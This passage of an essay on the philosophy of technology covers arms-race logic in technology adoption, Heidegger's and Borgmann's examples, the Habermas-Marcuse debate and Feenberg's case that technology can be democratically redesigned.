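Rivals can adopt a technology in this way even when they would all prefer restraint. Suppose two neighbouring states could each build a new long-range gun. The guns are expensive, and neither state wants to attack the other, but a state without the guns risks disaster if its neighbour has them. The table below shows how good each outcome is for one state, and it is the same for the other.

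| | Neighbour refrains | Neighbour builds guns |
|---|---|---|
| **State refrains** | 3 | −10 |
| **State builds guns** | 2 | 1 |

Both states do best if both refrain. But suppose each is only 90 per cent sure that the other will. Refraining is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7 on average, and building guns is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. Both states build, and each ends up with 1 instead of 3. Refraining is the better choice only if a state is more than eleven-twelfths (about 92 per cent) sure that its neighbour will refrain. Mutual restraint is harder with more rivals. If a state has nine neighbours, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of refraining, the chance that all nine will refrain is only 63 per cent. And if a state would enjoy being the only one with guns, so that the 2 in the table becomes a 4, it will build them however much it trusts its neighbour.

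The mechanism works even if rulers do not calculate. A ruler who refuses guns on principle may lose his territory to a neighbour who has them, leaving one fewer state without guns. Companies face a similar problem when a competitor finds a cheaper way to make the same product, and people often describe competition between AI companies in these terms.

Ellul had noticed much of this. He wrote that only a technical force can oppose a technical force, and that people who rely on traditional or moral means will lose, but he attributed the pressure to technique. Dafoe attributes it to rivals, whom a historian can identify, so his version escapes most of the objection that Ellul treats an abstraction as an agent. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, support Dafoe on one point. They argue that when states compete more intensely, their leaders are more willing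 to enact policies that speed up the adoption of new technology, because they want to avoid attack or coercion. Their argument concerns how fast countries adopt technology, most of it from abroad, so it explains less about why people invent one thing and not another.

### When competition does not decide

The mechanism fails when a state or company loses little by doing without a technology. Austria could leave its nuclear power station at Zwentendorf closed because it could get electricity from coal and the decision gave no neighbour power over it. The mechanism also fails when rivals are distant or the rivalry fades. Japan's rulers could restrict guns as long as the country was isolated. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them around 1990, when the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola.

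Rivals can also make restraint safer by checking on each other. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' tests from a distance. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect. Fear of retaliation can encourage restraint too. Britain and Germany kept large stocks of poison gas during the Second World War, but neither used it against the other's troops. Their restraint is a clear exception to what Ellul called "the principal law of our age", that people necessarily use every technique as soon as it is available.

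Even under strong competition, several technologies may remain viable. If two designs work equally well, rivals have no competitive reason to prefer either, so people can choose between them on other grounds. This leaves room for Feenberg's argument that people can redesign technology democratically. A country may need cheap electricity to keep up with its neighbours, but it can still decide whether to build a dam and which valley to flood.

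## The charge of nostalgia: farmhouses, bridges and hearths

Heidegger and Borgmann describe older things, most of them from the countryside or the pre-industrial household, to try to show what modern technology destroys. Their opponents call this nostalgia. Missing the past would not make the two men's claims wrong, so the charge becomes an objection only when critics add that the comparison is unfair. On this view, Heidegger and Borgmann pick the attractive parts of the old life, leave out the labour and the masters, and compare what remains with modern technology at its worst.

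### The jug, the bridge and the farmhouse

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger sets a silver chalice, an old windmill and a wooden bridge against coal mines and a power station. He explained what he valued in such objects in lectures between 1949 and 1951. One of them, "The Thing", is about a jug. A physicist would say that filling a jug with wine replaces the air inside it with a liquid. Heidegger accepts this but thinks it misses what makes the object a jug, which is that people pour from it. The water comes from a spring, and the wine from soil and sunshine. People drink from the jug when they are thirsty, or pour some out as an offering to the gods. Heidegger concludes that the jug brings together earth, sky, mortals and divinities. He calls these the "fourfold" and keeps the word "thing" for objects that gather them.

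In 1951 he applied this idea to buildings in a lecture to architects in Darmstadt. In the lecture, published in English as *Building Dwelling Thinking* (Heidegger, 1971), he argues that two strips of land become opposite banks only when a bridge crosses the stream between them. The bridge draws the fields on both sides towards the water, and lets the stream run its course and people come and go.

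The lecture ends with a Black Forest farmhouse that peasants built some two hundred years earlier. They placed it on a south-facing slope, out of the wind and close to a spring, and gave it a steep shingle roof that could carry snow. Inside, they made room for childbirth, for the coffin and for an altar corner behind the shared table. Heidegger thinks people can build this way only if they know how to "dwell", which means living on the earth in a way that spares and protects things. Plunkett (2024), in *Technology, Dwelling, and Nature as “Resource”*, reads dwelling as Heidegger's positive alternative to modern technology. On that reading, the farmhouse is important because it is the lecture's fullest picture of life outside enframing.

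### From the stove to central heating

Borgmann draws a similar contrast in more practical terms. *The Difference Between Things and Devices* (Borgmann, 1984) starts with the problem of keeping warm in Montana a hundred years earlier. He calls a good "available" when people can have it instantly, everywhere, safely and easily, and warmth then met none of these conditions. Nobody woke up to a warm house, because somebody first had to light the stove, after the work of felling trees and splitting and stacking logs. Some rooms had no heat at all. The fire could burn people or destroy the house, and it needed skill and constant attention.

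Besides warming the family, the stove drew their work and leisure to one place, and its coldness marked the morning. The mother built the fire, the children kept the firebox full and the father cut the wood. Borgmann calls the stove a "thing" because nobody could have its warmth without this setting and the effort that went with it.

Central heating supplies the warmth without the rest. Borgmann calls the warmth, which is the system's purpose, the "commodity", and the furnace and pipes the "machinery". Engineers can change the machinery completely, from coal to natural gas, while the commodity stays much the same. As the system improves, the residents see less of it. Borgmann calls anything that divides in this way into a prominent commodity and hidden machinery a "device". A wristwatch is another example, since its owner can just read the time whether it runs on a spring and balance wheel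 or a battery and quartz crystal.

Borgmann considers the objection that people could simply learn how their devices work. He replies that the knowledge would remain in their heads, because nobody can repair a microcircuit by hand, and that they would still learn nothing from the machinery about the person who made it or the region it came from.

His "device paradigm" is the claim that this pattern now shapes most of daily life. He does not condemn every device, but he fears that people who live mainly among devices will have little left to do except consume. To counter this, he recommends "focal practices", activities that demand skill and attention and connect people with one another or with a place. He takes the term from the Latin *focus*, meaning hearth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)* gives running, baseball, storytelling and the "culture of the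 table", the cooking and sharing of meals, as examples. A takeaway hamburger may be as filling as a homemade one, but the drive-through customer learns nothing about where the food came from or how it was prepared.

### What the examples leave out

In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg calls Heidegger's contrast between the chalice and the dam tendentious, and the history of the silver supports Feenberg. Thousands of slaves at Laurion mined much of the silver that Athenian craftsmen used. Heidegger traces modern industry back to the mine, but he begins his account of the chalice with the metal already on the silversmith's bench. If he had compared ancient mines with modern ones, the ancient world would have looked no gentler.

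Heidegger's description of the farmhouse is just as incomplete. On many large Black Forest farms one child inherited everything, and siblings who stayed often worked for the heir as farmhands or maids. Heidegger mentions the places for childbirth and for the coffin, but not that around 1870 about a quarter of German babies died before their first birthday.

Theodor Adorno, a leading member of the Frankfurt School, made the best-known attack on this side of Heidegger in *The Jargon of Authenticity* (1964). He ridiculed a talk from the 1930s in which Heidegger explained that he had refused a chair in Berlin after an old farmer he asked for advice silently shook his head. Adorno objected that Heidegger used the farmer as a symbol of rootedness and ignored that small farmers by then survived only with help from the industrial society he contrasted them with. Feenberg (2020), in *Philosophy of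 Technology at the Crossroads*, mentions the television aerials on Black Forest peasants' homes to illustrate Heidegger's view that technology leaves nothing untouched. The aerials also suggest that the peasants wanted something their old houses lacked.

Bosschaert and Blok report that the philosophers Mario Bunge and Joseph Margolis complained in 1979 and 1983 that the classical critics arbitrarily favoured the experience of rural societies. Heidegger had written a lyrical description of a Greek temple that makes the rock, sea and storm around it stand out. To test how much depends on the choice of example, the American philosopher Don Ihde rewrote the passage with a nuclear power station in place of the temple, and the description still worked. This suggests that much of the temple's power in Heidegger's text comes from his prose.

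Borgmann's hearth raises the question of who did the work. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the American historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan studied how household technology had divided labour since colonial times. Cooking over a fire took the whole family, with men cutting and hauling the fuel while women cooked. Iron stoves burned less wood, and coal and gas later made woodcutting unnecessary, so men and children lost most of their household jobs. Women kept theirs and gained new ones as meals grew more elaborate and standards of cleanliness rose. Cowan's history partly supports Borgmann, because cooking over a fire did require cooperation, which new equipment ended. But it undermines his claim that devices relieve people of burdens, since in many homes they relieved the father and left the mother to work alone. Borgmann writes that the stove gave family members "tasks that defined their place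 in the household", but he never asks whether the mother wanted hers.

He also understates the dangers of the fire itself. He lists burns and house fires, but mentions wood smoke only as a smell that belonged to the rhythm of the seasons. The World Health Organization has estimated that smoke from household fires and simple stoves caused about 3.2 million deaths in 2020. Most of the victims lived in poorer countries, where families cook indoors with wood, dung or charcoal. A stove with a good chimney in Montana is less dangerous than the figure suggests, but the figure is a fair measure of the harm that hearths still do in many households. An article on medieval.eu describes the early medieval hall, which had its fire in the middle, as cold and smoky.

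People who grew up around one warm room also disagree about it. Mansfield's *Dwelling with Smoke and Fire*, a history of the vanished hearth, includes memories from people who found sharing the room horrible because everyone quarrelled and got in each other's way. Christianity Today's *Rekindling Old Fires* (2002), an admiring article about Borgmann, mentions only parents with invaluable skills and children who carried wood and stirred the soup.

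Borgmann's longest example of the old way of life is an English wheelwright's shop described in George Sturt's memoir. The shop's craftsmen knew the soil, hills and horses of each farm, and shaped a wagon to suit them, often to a sixteenth of an inch. Borgmann adds that this world had different groups but no opposed classes, and that "kindly feeling" joined employer and employed, though his source for that feeling is Sturt, who was the employer. Sturt did record some gains from machinery. He wrote that workmen later earned more than he had ever made in profit, and that work had become less interesting but much surer in its results.

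Hidden machinery also predates modern industry. Carpo (2021), in *Central Heating*, calls medieval heating a "sorry ad-hoc operation" that followed the loss of Roman engineering. Wealthy Romans had warm floors because slaves fed a furnace out of sight, so for the owner warmth was already close to a commodity. Borgmann anticipates a related case, the feudal household, and replies that servants never relieved the lord and lady completely, because the couple still had to reckon with the servants' moods, disobedience and frailty. This reply leaves out the servants' own experience.

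### The motorway bridge

Heidegger denied that he wanted to return to the past. After describing the farmhouse, he says that he is not proposing a return to such houses or suggesting that one would be possible. In the same lecture he lists a city bridge, an old stone bridge and a motorway bridge, and says that bridges always escort people on their way, each time differently. He also allows that a bridge still gathers the fourfold even where people have pushed the divine presence aside, so this gathering is not limited to old bridges with a saint's statue.

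Dreyfus and Spinosa (1997) build a defence on this passage in *Highway bridges and feasts*. They take Heidegger to think that people can affirm technological things as long as they can also relate to simple ones, such as footbridges and family meals, because they keep more than one way of making sense of the world. Borgmann is stricter, since he thinks a device like central heating is too dispersed for anyone to engage with it skilfully.

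Heidegger's example of the motorway bridge shows that he did not regard old objects as good and new ones as bad. But he gives it one sentence, which ties it to calculated long-distance traffic, and calculation is his usual complaint about modern technology. The example also creates a difficulty for his other work, because if a motorway bridge can gather a world, a hydroelectric dam might do so too. Engineers live beside a dam, walkers cross it and a town may grow up around it. Heidegger gives no test that would include the bridge but exclude the dam.

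Heidegger's denial also answers only part of the charge, because a person can judge the present by an idealised past without hoping to restore it. He uses the farmhouse this way, to show what building was like when people knew how to dwell. His audience had more urgent reasons to think about houses. The architect Adam Sharr notes that a fifth of German homes had been destroyed in the war, and that West Germany needed some two and a half million houses for refugees and another million for young families. Heidegger called the shortage hard and bitter, but he said that the real plight was that people must ever learn to dwell. He may have been right that new flats would not cure that kind of homelessness, but a family sharing a kitchen with strangers could still have asked why its own plight was less real.

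### Reform within technological society

Borgmann has a better defence. He credits technology with conquering hunger and disease, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy he distinguishes between bad burdens, such as dying of cholera, and good ones, such as cooking for friends. He thought technology was most useful between about 1850 and 1950, and that it was then used increasingly for frivolous conveniences. He wanted people to keep their devices but move them from the centre of life to the background, and governments to pay for trails, sports fields and jazz festivals. He admitted that such proposals might look like "pretty weak tea" beside climate change and inequality.

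Even so, Borgmann's picture of public celebration owes much to the premodern European village, with its church feasts and its nobility. Nancy Manikko, Pieter Tijmes and others have objected that old and new practices are hard to compare, because people once tended fires to survive and now light them for pleasure. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek goes further, arguing that Borgmann conflates the effort a task requires with the meaning people find in it. A CD player removes the effort of making music, but it lets more people listen with full attention.

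In *Borgmann, Technology and the Good Life? and the Empirical Turn*, Achterhuis (2002) uses Borgmann's favourite examples against him. He notes that running depends on modern infrastructure and equipment, and that at a family supper in Tuscany described by Ihde, the buildings, the clothes and nearly all the food come in some way from a technological culture. These examples weaken the idea that focal practices survive from a world before devices, since most people can run for pleasure only because machines have spared them exhausting work. They don't undermine Borgmann's proposal for reform, because he never asked people to give up running shoes.

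Borgmann also claimed that people in technologically advanced countries were no happier than people elsewhere. The philosopher Gordon Brittan cited the survey research of Ruut Veenhoven against him, and Borgmann seems to have conceded the point. Achterhuis argues that the concession should have weakened his critique more than it did, because Borgmann had promised to judge technology by its own standards, and technology is supposed to bring happiness. If people say they are happy with television, Borgmann has to call them addicted or find a better reason to object.

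### The device paradigm without the hearth

Borgmann claims that when a device supplies a good and hides how it does so, its users miss the skills, knowledge and contact with others that they would have gained by getting the good for themselves. They may not notice, because they judge the device only by the good it supplies. This claim does not depend on the example of the stove.

Satellite navigation is a suitable test. Two people drive across the same city today, one following spoken directions and the other planning a route from a map. Both arrive, but only the second has had to learn how the streets connect. In 2020 the neuroscientists Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used satellite navigation more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. People with a poor sense of direction might use it more, so the researchers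 retested 13 of the drivers three years later and found that spatial memory had declined most in those who had used satellite navigation most in the meantime. The second sample was small, but the result is what Borgmann would expect, and it doesn't depend on a rosy picture of the past.

The device paradigm can also be tested in offices. *Human Values and Digital Work*, an ethnographic study, applies it to an organization's information systems. It suggests that people who treat these systems as a way to prosper without effort can lose sight of the human values in their work.

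The restated claim identifies a loss but does not show that it outweighs the benefit. An ambulance driver in an unfamiliar district should follow the spoken directions. People may also spend the time a device saves on something more demanding than the task it replaced, and Borgmann cannot rule this out by describing the device. He can reasonably ask whether they do, and whether a different design, such as a navigation system that shows the whole map and lets the driver choose, would preserve more of the skill with little drawback.

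The broader claim, that a life full of devices tends towards disengagement, is less convincing. Borgmann held that people who meet through computers become disposable to one another, like water from a tap. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg objects that this compares the most memorable conversations in person with the worst ones online. He had studied an online discussion group for people with ALS, a disease that causes gradual paralysis, and their carers. In 1995 about 500 people read the group and dozens wrote in it, often about dying and sexual desire. Feenberg thinks some of them wrote so frankly because the computer was their only connection. The group also drew up a list of priorities and presented it to the ALS Society of America. Many of these patients could not easily have travelled to a meeting, so without the computer they would often not have had these conversations.

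## Habermas's defence of technical reason against Marcuse and Heidegger

Marcuse wanted machines to take over most necessary labour and hoped for a kind of science that nobody had yet practised, so the charge of nostalgia hardly fits him. Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), the best-known philosopher of the Frankfurt School's second generation, still thought the hope for a new science was romantic. He agreed with Marcuse that experts and administrators were settling questions that citizens should discuss, but he denied that technology as such was the cause. He also had an older quarrel with Heidegger, whose history of being, he thought, left nobody responsible for anything.

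### Marcuse's new science

In the sixth chapter of *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse argues that modern science lends itself to domination even when scientists don't intend it. Since Galileo, physicists have described nature by what they can measure and have stopped asking what anything is for. Something without a purpose can be used for any purpose, so nature comes to look like "stuff of control and organization". Marcuse quotes Heidegger in support. Meanwhile, employers were buying labour by the hour, as a quantity like any other. Marcuse concludes that science is so useful to such a society because of its neutrality, which its defenders cite as proof of its innocence. Domination now continues "not only through technology but as technology", and people accept it because it looks like a technical necessity and makes their lives more comfortable.

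Marcuse anticipates the objection that machines are neutral. He admits that a computer can serve a capitalist or a socialist administration, and that a particle accelerator can serve a war party or a peace party. But he thinks that once nearly all production depends on technology, technology shapes an entire culture.

If domination is part of scientific method, a revolution that only changed who owned the laboratories would not remove the domination. Marcuse therefore expected scientists in a peaceful society to form other concepts of nature and establish "essentially different facts". Their technology would bring out nature's own possibilities instead of exploiting it for profit or power. Feenberg (1996), in *Marcuse or Habermas*, illustrates the idea by contrasting Ludwig Mies van der Rohe, whose buildings he sees as displays of power, with Frank Lloyd Wright, who tried to fit his to their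 surroundings.

Marcuse's own example supports only part of this. He points out that Galileo's stars had been there in antiquity, and a different society made people observe them in a new way. Society evidently affects what scientists study. But an ancient Greek with a telescope would have seen the same moons around Jupiter, and Marcuse never names a fact that scientists in a freer society would find different.

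### Work, interaction and the human body

Habermas (1968) replied in *Technik und Wissenschaft als "Ideologie"?*, an essay for Marcuse's seventieth birthday known in English as "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'". He credits Marcuse with noticing that the political role of rising productivity had changed. Marxists had expected higher productivity to show workers how unnecessary their hardships were, but it now served to justify the existing order. Habermas nevertheless rejects the idea that scientific method itself is to blame.

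Habermas distinguishes two kinds of action. In purposive-rational action, or "work", people choose means to a given end and judge them by whether they succeed. In communicative action, or "interaction", people coordinate by reaching an understanding and following shared norms. If an engineer ignores the rules of statics, her bridge falls down whatever anyone thinks of her. If she breaks a promise to the town, the townspeople can ask her for reasons and blame her. Habermas classes technology entirely as work.

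He supports this with a history of tools taken from the German anthropologist Arnold Gehlen. Tools first strengthened and replaced the work of the hands and legs, then the body's energy, then the work of the eyes, ears and skin, and finally that of the brain. A cart, a steam engine, a microscope and a computer could illustrate the four stages. Since these tools take over what people's bodies already do when they work, Habermas calls technology a project "of the human species as a whole" and not of one class or period. He cannot see how people could exchange their technology for a qualitatively different kind as long as they have human bodies and live by labour.

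Habermas accepts that people can adopt another attitude to nature, treating animals, plants and even stones as partners in communication. He finds this idea strangely attractive, but thinks the attitude belongs to interaction and cannot replace what technology does. He traces Marcuse's hope to an old promise of Jewish and Protestant mystics that fallen nature would rise again. On his account, this promise reached the philosopher Friedrich Schelling and the young Marx, and secretly guided the older members of the Frankfurt School.

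Feenberg thinks this criticism is unfair, since Marcuse never recommended "chatting with nature". Marcuse wanted people to recognise that nature has possibilities of its own and to take account of them in their technical work. For example, a forester who lets a mixed wood renew itself still uses saws and still needs them to cut well.

Habermas's argument from the body also proves less than he claims. He writes that people cannot give up technology, "and indeed our technology", but needing technology doesn't mean needing the kind we have. A bicycle and a car both extend the legs, and the need to travel doesn't determine which one a city should plan for. The argument shows that people will always need tools that work, which rules out a technology based on communion with nature but leaves many other kinds to choose from.

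Habermas's criticism is stronger where he points out that Marcuse wavers. In many passages of *One-Dimensional Man*, only a society's institutions and values change, while its existing technology serves better goals, which does not require a new science. Feenberg has also lowered his expectations of Marcuse's proposal for a new science. In *A New Concept of Reason?*, he finds it more plausible for the social sciences than for the natural ones, and observes that social movements began to challenge science and technology without waiting for the socialist revolution that Marcuse had thought necessary.

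### Technical and practical questions

Habermas thinks technical thinking becomes dangerous when it spreads to practical questions. Technical questions are about the best means to a given end, while practical questions are about how people want to live together. An economist can estimate how a higher interest rate will affect prices and jobs, but how many jobs a country should risk for stable prices is a practical question. A minister who presents the rate as the only technically correct one takes that question away from the public.

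Habermas thinks governments in advanced capitalism have a strong motive to do this because they spend most of their effort on keeping the economy stable. Politics then turns into a search for technical solutions, and governments justify the results by pointing to scientific progress. Habermas calls the resulting outlook "technocratic consciousness". Oraldi (2023) explains in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory* that he considered it less ideological than earlier ideologies because it contains no picture of the good life, and harder to criticise for the same reason. Technocrats seem to promise only that things will work, which gives people less to argue with than the promises of a priest or a nationalist.

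Habermas's remedy is to revive public discussion. An essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books notes that he already distinguished two kinds of rationalization in 1968. Technical work becomes more rational when people find more effective means. Institutions become more rational when people can discuss their norms openly, without threats or forbidden subjects. This distinction is also a reply to Ellul and Heidegger, because technical progress does not have to come at the expense of institutional progress.

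Habermas developed the idea in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). He contrasts the "system", in which money and administrative power coordinate what people do, with the "lifeworld" of everyday understanding. He argues that modern societies need both, but that the system can "colonize" the lifeworld. His main example is the law of the welfare state, which protects families but can also replace trust and conversation with official procedures.

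Iijima (2025), in *Habermas' Critique of Marcuse and the Communicative Turn*, argues that Habermas was trying to rescue Marcuse's theory, and Habermas's account of technocracy does keep much of it. The sociologist Ben Agger, an ally of Marcuse, objected in 1976 that Marcuse was closer to Marx and that Habermas's position led only to political reform. These objections would trouble a Marxist, but they do not make a new physics any more likely.

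### Heidegger and responsibility

Habermas had first become known for protesting Heidegger's publication of his 1935 lectures, which contained praise of Nazism. The protest appeared in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in July 1953, when Habermas was 24. Pensky (2026), in *Jürgen Habermas*, translates its title as "Thinking with Heidegger Against Heidegger".

Habermas admired *Being and Time*, which made the publication of Heidegger's 1935 lectures harder for him to understand. He asked whether readers should now explain the planned murder of millions as a fateful error in the history of being. He considered it a crime for which the people who committed it were responsible. He also noticed that Heidegger's message had changed with the political situation. In 1935 Heidegger praised violent, creative heroes, and after the war he spoke of protecting and listening, but he kept his contempt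 for a fallen age and his call to rise above it.

The journalist Christian Lewalter defended Heidegger in the weekly *Die Zeit*. He took the disputed sentence to mean that Nazism was a symptom of the tragic collision between technology and human beings, and Heidegger wrote to the paper to confirm this reading. Heidegger's letter did little to help him, because calling Nazism a symptom implies that nobody is responsible for it.

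Habermas made the criticism more general in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985). He argued that by treating fascism as a destiny, Heidegger could treat even his own support for it as an error of the age. Habermas also objected that Heidegger's talk of being has no testable content, yet encourages readers to submit to an authority whose demands are unspecified. This resembles his complaint about technocrats, since a minister who appeals to technical necessity and a philosopher who appeals to destiny both present conclusions that nobody has to defend.

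Heidegger's admirers can reply that explaining a crime does not excuse it. Historians trace Hitler's rise to mass unemployment without acquitting the people who ran the camps. This is true in general, but those historians also report who gave the orders, and such people have no role in Heidegger's history of being.

The criticism concerns the content of Heidegger's theory, so it doesn't commit the genetic fallacy. In *Work and Weltanschauung*, Habermas (1990) thought Heidegger's behaviour after 1945 called for moral judgement even more than his political engagement under the Nazis did. He did not want that judgement to decide the value of Heidegger's philosophy, but he thought it fair to ask whether Heidegger's politics had influenced it.

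### Feenberg on neutral technology

Feenberg thinks Habermas won the initial debate with Marcuse but left a large gap in his own theory. If technology is neutral within its proper sphere, critics can ask how far that sphere should extend but not how people should design the technology within it. Feenberg points out that the word "technology" does not appear in the index of *The Theory of Communicative Action*. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism* he pairs Habermas with Heidegger, because both give technical action a fixed essence and so allow reformers to adjust only its boundaries.

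His main argument, which he develops from an essay by Marcuse on the sociologist Max Weber, concerns efficiency. Efficiency is the ratio of output to input in every society, but to calculate it someone has to decide what counts as an output, an input, a waste product or a hazard. If a mill owner leaves the workers' damaged lungs out of the costs, the cheapest way of spinning cotton may be a dusty one. If the law makes him pay for the damage, better ventilation may be cheaper. The arithmetic is neutral in both cases, but the resulting mill reflects a choice about which costs to count.

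Feenberg imagines Habermas replying that this argument confuses a principle with its application, since people also apply moral principles badly. Feenberg answers that someone who applies a principle of fairness only to his friends violates that principle, whereas a manager who raises profits by making a job more painful has not violated any principle of efficiency. Criticism of the manager has to rest on a moral norm, and managers often cite efficiency to keep such norms out of the discussion.

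Some of Habermas's own statements support Feenberg. In 1968 he wrote that "social interests still determine the direction, functions, and pace of technical progress", and in an earlier essay he argued that science cannot choose between technologies that work equally well. Oraldi uses this ambiguity to defend part of Habermas's position, arguing that Habermas can still say all technology serves a general human interest in controlling the environment, as long as he stops equating technology with technical reasoning. A loom, for example, serves the general interest in cloth, and its design may also serve its owner's particular interest.

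### The assembly line

The moving assembly line at Henry Ford's factory near Detroit illustrates what Habermas, Marcuse and Heidegger disagree about. In 1913 and 1914 it cut the time to assemble a car's chassis from about twelve hours to about an hour and a half. The work was so monotonous that men quit in large numbers, and Ford roughly doubled pay to keep his workers.

On the opening page of *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse asks ironically what could be more rational than "the suppression of individuality" in mechanised work. He would say that domination is part of the assembly line, because Ford's engineers timed workers' movements just as they measured the strength of steel. Higher pay makes the workers more comfortable and the arrangement harder to question. A new owner, even a socialist state, would take over the domination along with the line. Marcuse would want a different technology,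 but he does not describe one that would build cars.

Habermas would separate the technical questions about an assembly line from the practical ones. Whether a conveyor brings the wheels to the axles sooner is a technical matter for engineers. How long the shift should be, how fast the belt may run and who benefits from the time it saves are practical matters for workers, managers and legislators to discuss. On this view, the company does wrong when it presents the speed of the belt as a technical necessity. A trade union could use this distinction immediately to demand a slower belt or a shorter shift, but it would find no reason in Habermas's theory to ask for a different machine.

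Feenberg would object that the conveyor already settles some of the practical questions. It sets the pace, so a foreman hardly needs to give orders, and it separates workers who might otherwise plan the job together. He would therefore want workers to have a say in the design. This would not require a new science, because the same mechanics applies to every way of building a car.

At Volvo's Uddevalla plant in Sweden, which opened in 1989, small teams assembled whole cars that stood still instead of moving along a conveyor. The plant's defenders said that it had become about as productive as Volvo's own conveyor plant in Gothenburg. Its critics replied that Toyota and General Motors built cars much faster on a line in California. Volvo closed the plant in 1993, during a slump in sales. If the defenders were right, engineering did not dictate the conveyor, which is what Feenberg would expect.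 Even if the critics were right, someone still had to decide whether better work justified slower production. Volvo's managers made that decision, although by Habermas's own account it was a practical question.

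## Feenberg's case that technology can be democratically redesigned

Teams of workers and a moving conveyor can both build cars, so a company can't choose between them on engineering grounds alone. In *Democratic Rationalization*, first published in 1992, Feenberg argues from such cases that technical criteria usually leave several workable designs open, and that the interests of the groups involved decide which one wins. In his account, engineers then write the winners' assumptions into standards that later look purely technical. People whom the design harms or ignores can challenge it and sometimes get it changed.

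Feenberg calls such changes "democratic rationalization" as a challenge to the German sociologist Max Weber. Weber used "rationalization" for the growing role of calculation and control in social life, and expected it to end in an "iron cage" of bureaucracy. In his view, people who disliked the cage could only protest against rational organisation itself. Feenberg thinks they can also demand rational organisation that takes account of more people's needs.

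### The bicycle

Philosophers call a choice "underdetermined" when the relevant criteria do not settle it. Feenberg's main example of an underdetermined design comes from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's 1984 study of the early bicycle. In the 1870s sportsmen rode the high-wheeler, whose pedals turned a huge front wheel directly. Each turn of the pedals moved the rider forward by the wheel's circumference, which was about 4.7 metres for a wheel 1.5 metres across but only 2.2 metres for one 70 centimetres across. The big wheel was fast but unstable, and a rider could pitch over the front. Some young racers enjoyed the danger, but people who wanted transport preferred the "safety" bicycle, which had wheels of similar size and, in its successful form, a chain that made up for the smaller wheel.

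The two designs served different needs and shared the market for years, and Feenberg stresses that neither was an early stage of the other. Pinch and Bijker use the term "interpretative flexibility" for this kind of disagreement, in which groups differ over what an object is for as well as how good it is.

The problem can also change while people are solving it. John Dunlop introduced his air-filled tyre in 1888 as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists, who did not mind vibration, laughed at it until riders who used it began to win.

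The tyre also shows a limit of the argument. Once the chain and the air tyre had made the safety bicycle faster, racers had a good technical reason to switch, and the high-wheeler soon disappeared. Social interests explain why both designs existed and why makers kept improving the safety bicycle, but measured speed did much to decide which design survived. Feenberg's argument requires only that the choice was once open, but people who want to redesign a mature technology may have less room than its inventors had.

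### Children and factory machinery

Determinists also hold that society must adapt to whatever its machines require. Feenberg tests this against the British parliamentary debate on the Factory Bill of 1844. Lord Ashley wanted to limit the working hours of women and children. Factory owners had machinery designed for small workers and treated child labor as a technical necessity. Sir James Graham, the Home Secretary, warned that with foreign competitors so close, shorter hours "would be fatal".

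Parliament imposed a ten-hour day for women and young people in 1847, and the cotton industry kept growing. Feenberg adds that children became pupils, and later came to work with skills that machine designers learned to expect. But the change was slower than his account suggests. The 1844 Act still let children start in textile mills at eight, for about half a day, and part-time mill work by schoolchildren lasted until about 1921, so owners had decades to change their machines. The history refutes Graham's prediction about hours, but it can't show what a sudden ban on child labour would have done in 1844.

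### Steamboat boilers and the technical code

Feenberg uses "technical code" to mean the standards that build a society's choices, such as those about safety, into a technical design. His best example is the American steamboat. Boilers often exploded when they weakened with age or crews pushed them too hard. After several deadly accidents in 1816, the city of Philadelphia asked experts how to build safer boilers. In 1837 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia scientific society, sent Congress detailed recommendations based on a study of boiler construction. Boilermakers and steamboat owners resisted, and the owners pointed out that passenger numbers were still rising. Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852, after about 5,000 people had died in steamboat accidents. The accident rate fell sharply once the rules required changes such as thicker boiler walls and safety valves.

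Congress had expert advice on boiler safety for fifteen years before it acted effectively, so ignorance explains little of the delay. It had yet to make a political judgement about how much danger passengers should have to accept. Once the law had made that judgement, it was literally "cast in iron". An owner who thins a boiler wall to save money now commits a crime, and nobody regards the proper thickness as a cost of safety. Feenberg concludes that such regulation changes what a boiler is and should not count as a trade-off between safety and wealth.

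This goes too far, because thicker walls still need more iron, even if accountants don't list it separately. But he is right that cost estimates usually take existing standards for granted, so they make proposed standards look expensive while ignoring what the old ones cost. He also admits that new demands have visible costs until designers find a better solution, which he says they usually do. He supports this claim with favourable examples and never counts the cases in which designers failed.

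The boiler rules had another advantage, which Feenberg does not discuss, in that they applied to all owners at once, so a careful owner no longer risked losing business to a cheaper and more dangerous rival. Dafoe argues that competition can force rivals to adopt a technology they would all prefer to avoid. Congress could remove that pressure because it had authority over every competitor on American rivers.

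### The two instrumentalizations

Feenberg partly accepts Heidegger and Marcuse's description of technology as treating the world as raw material. He gives it a limited place in his own theory by distinguishing two aspects of technical action. In *primary instrumentalization*, people take something out of its surroundings and strip away whatever is useless to them, as loggers do when they fell a tree and remove its branches and bark. In *secondary instrumentalization*, people fit the result into a network of other things and give it a social meaning. For example, the building trade needs boards of a certain width and thickness, the law lets loggers cut only certain trees, and only boards that meet such requirements count as lumber.

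Many readers took "primary" and "secondary instrumentalization" to mean that a neutral technical operation comes first and society adds its values afterwards. In *Critical Constructivism*, a later exposition and defence of his theory, Feenberg explains that he meant two aspects of a single process. For example, loggers choose a tree with the boards already in mind. He takes some of the blame for the confusion because he had once written that capitalism eliminates secondary instrumentalizations, when in fact it replaces traditional ones with its own. In 2017 he renamed the two aspects "causal functionalization" and "cultural functionalization".

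This distinction matters to his quarrel with Heidegger. If technology consisted only of stripping things down to their uses, reformers could do little except use it less. On Feenberg's account, every design also includes decisions about what to connect and whom to serve, and people can make those decisions differently. A law requiring loggers to leave old trees standing for nesting birds changes the technical practice of forestry without ending logging.

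### Minitel users and AIDS patients

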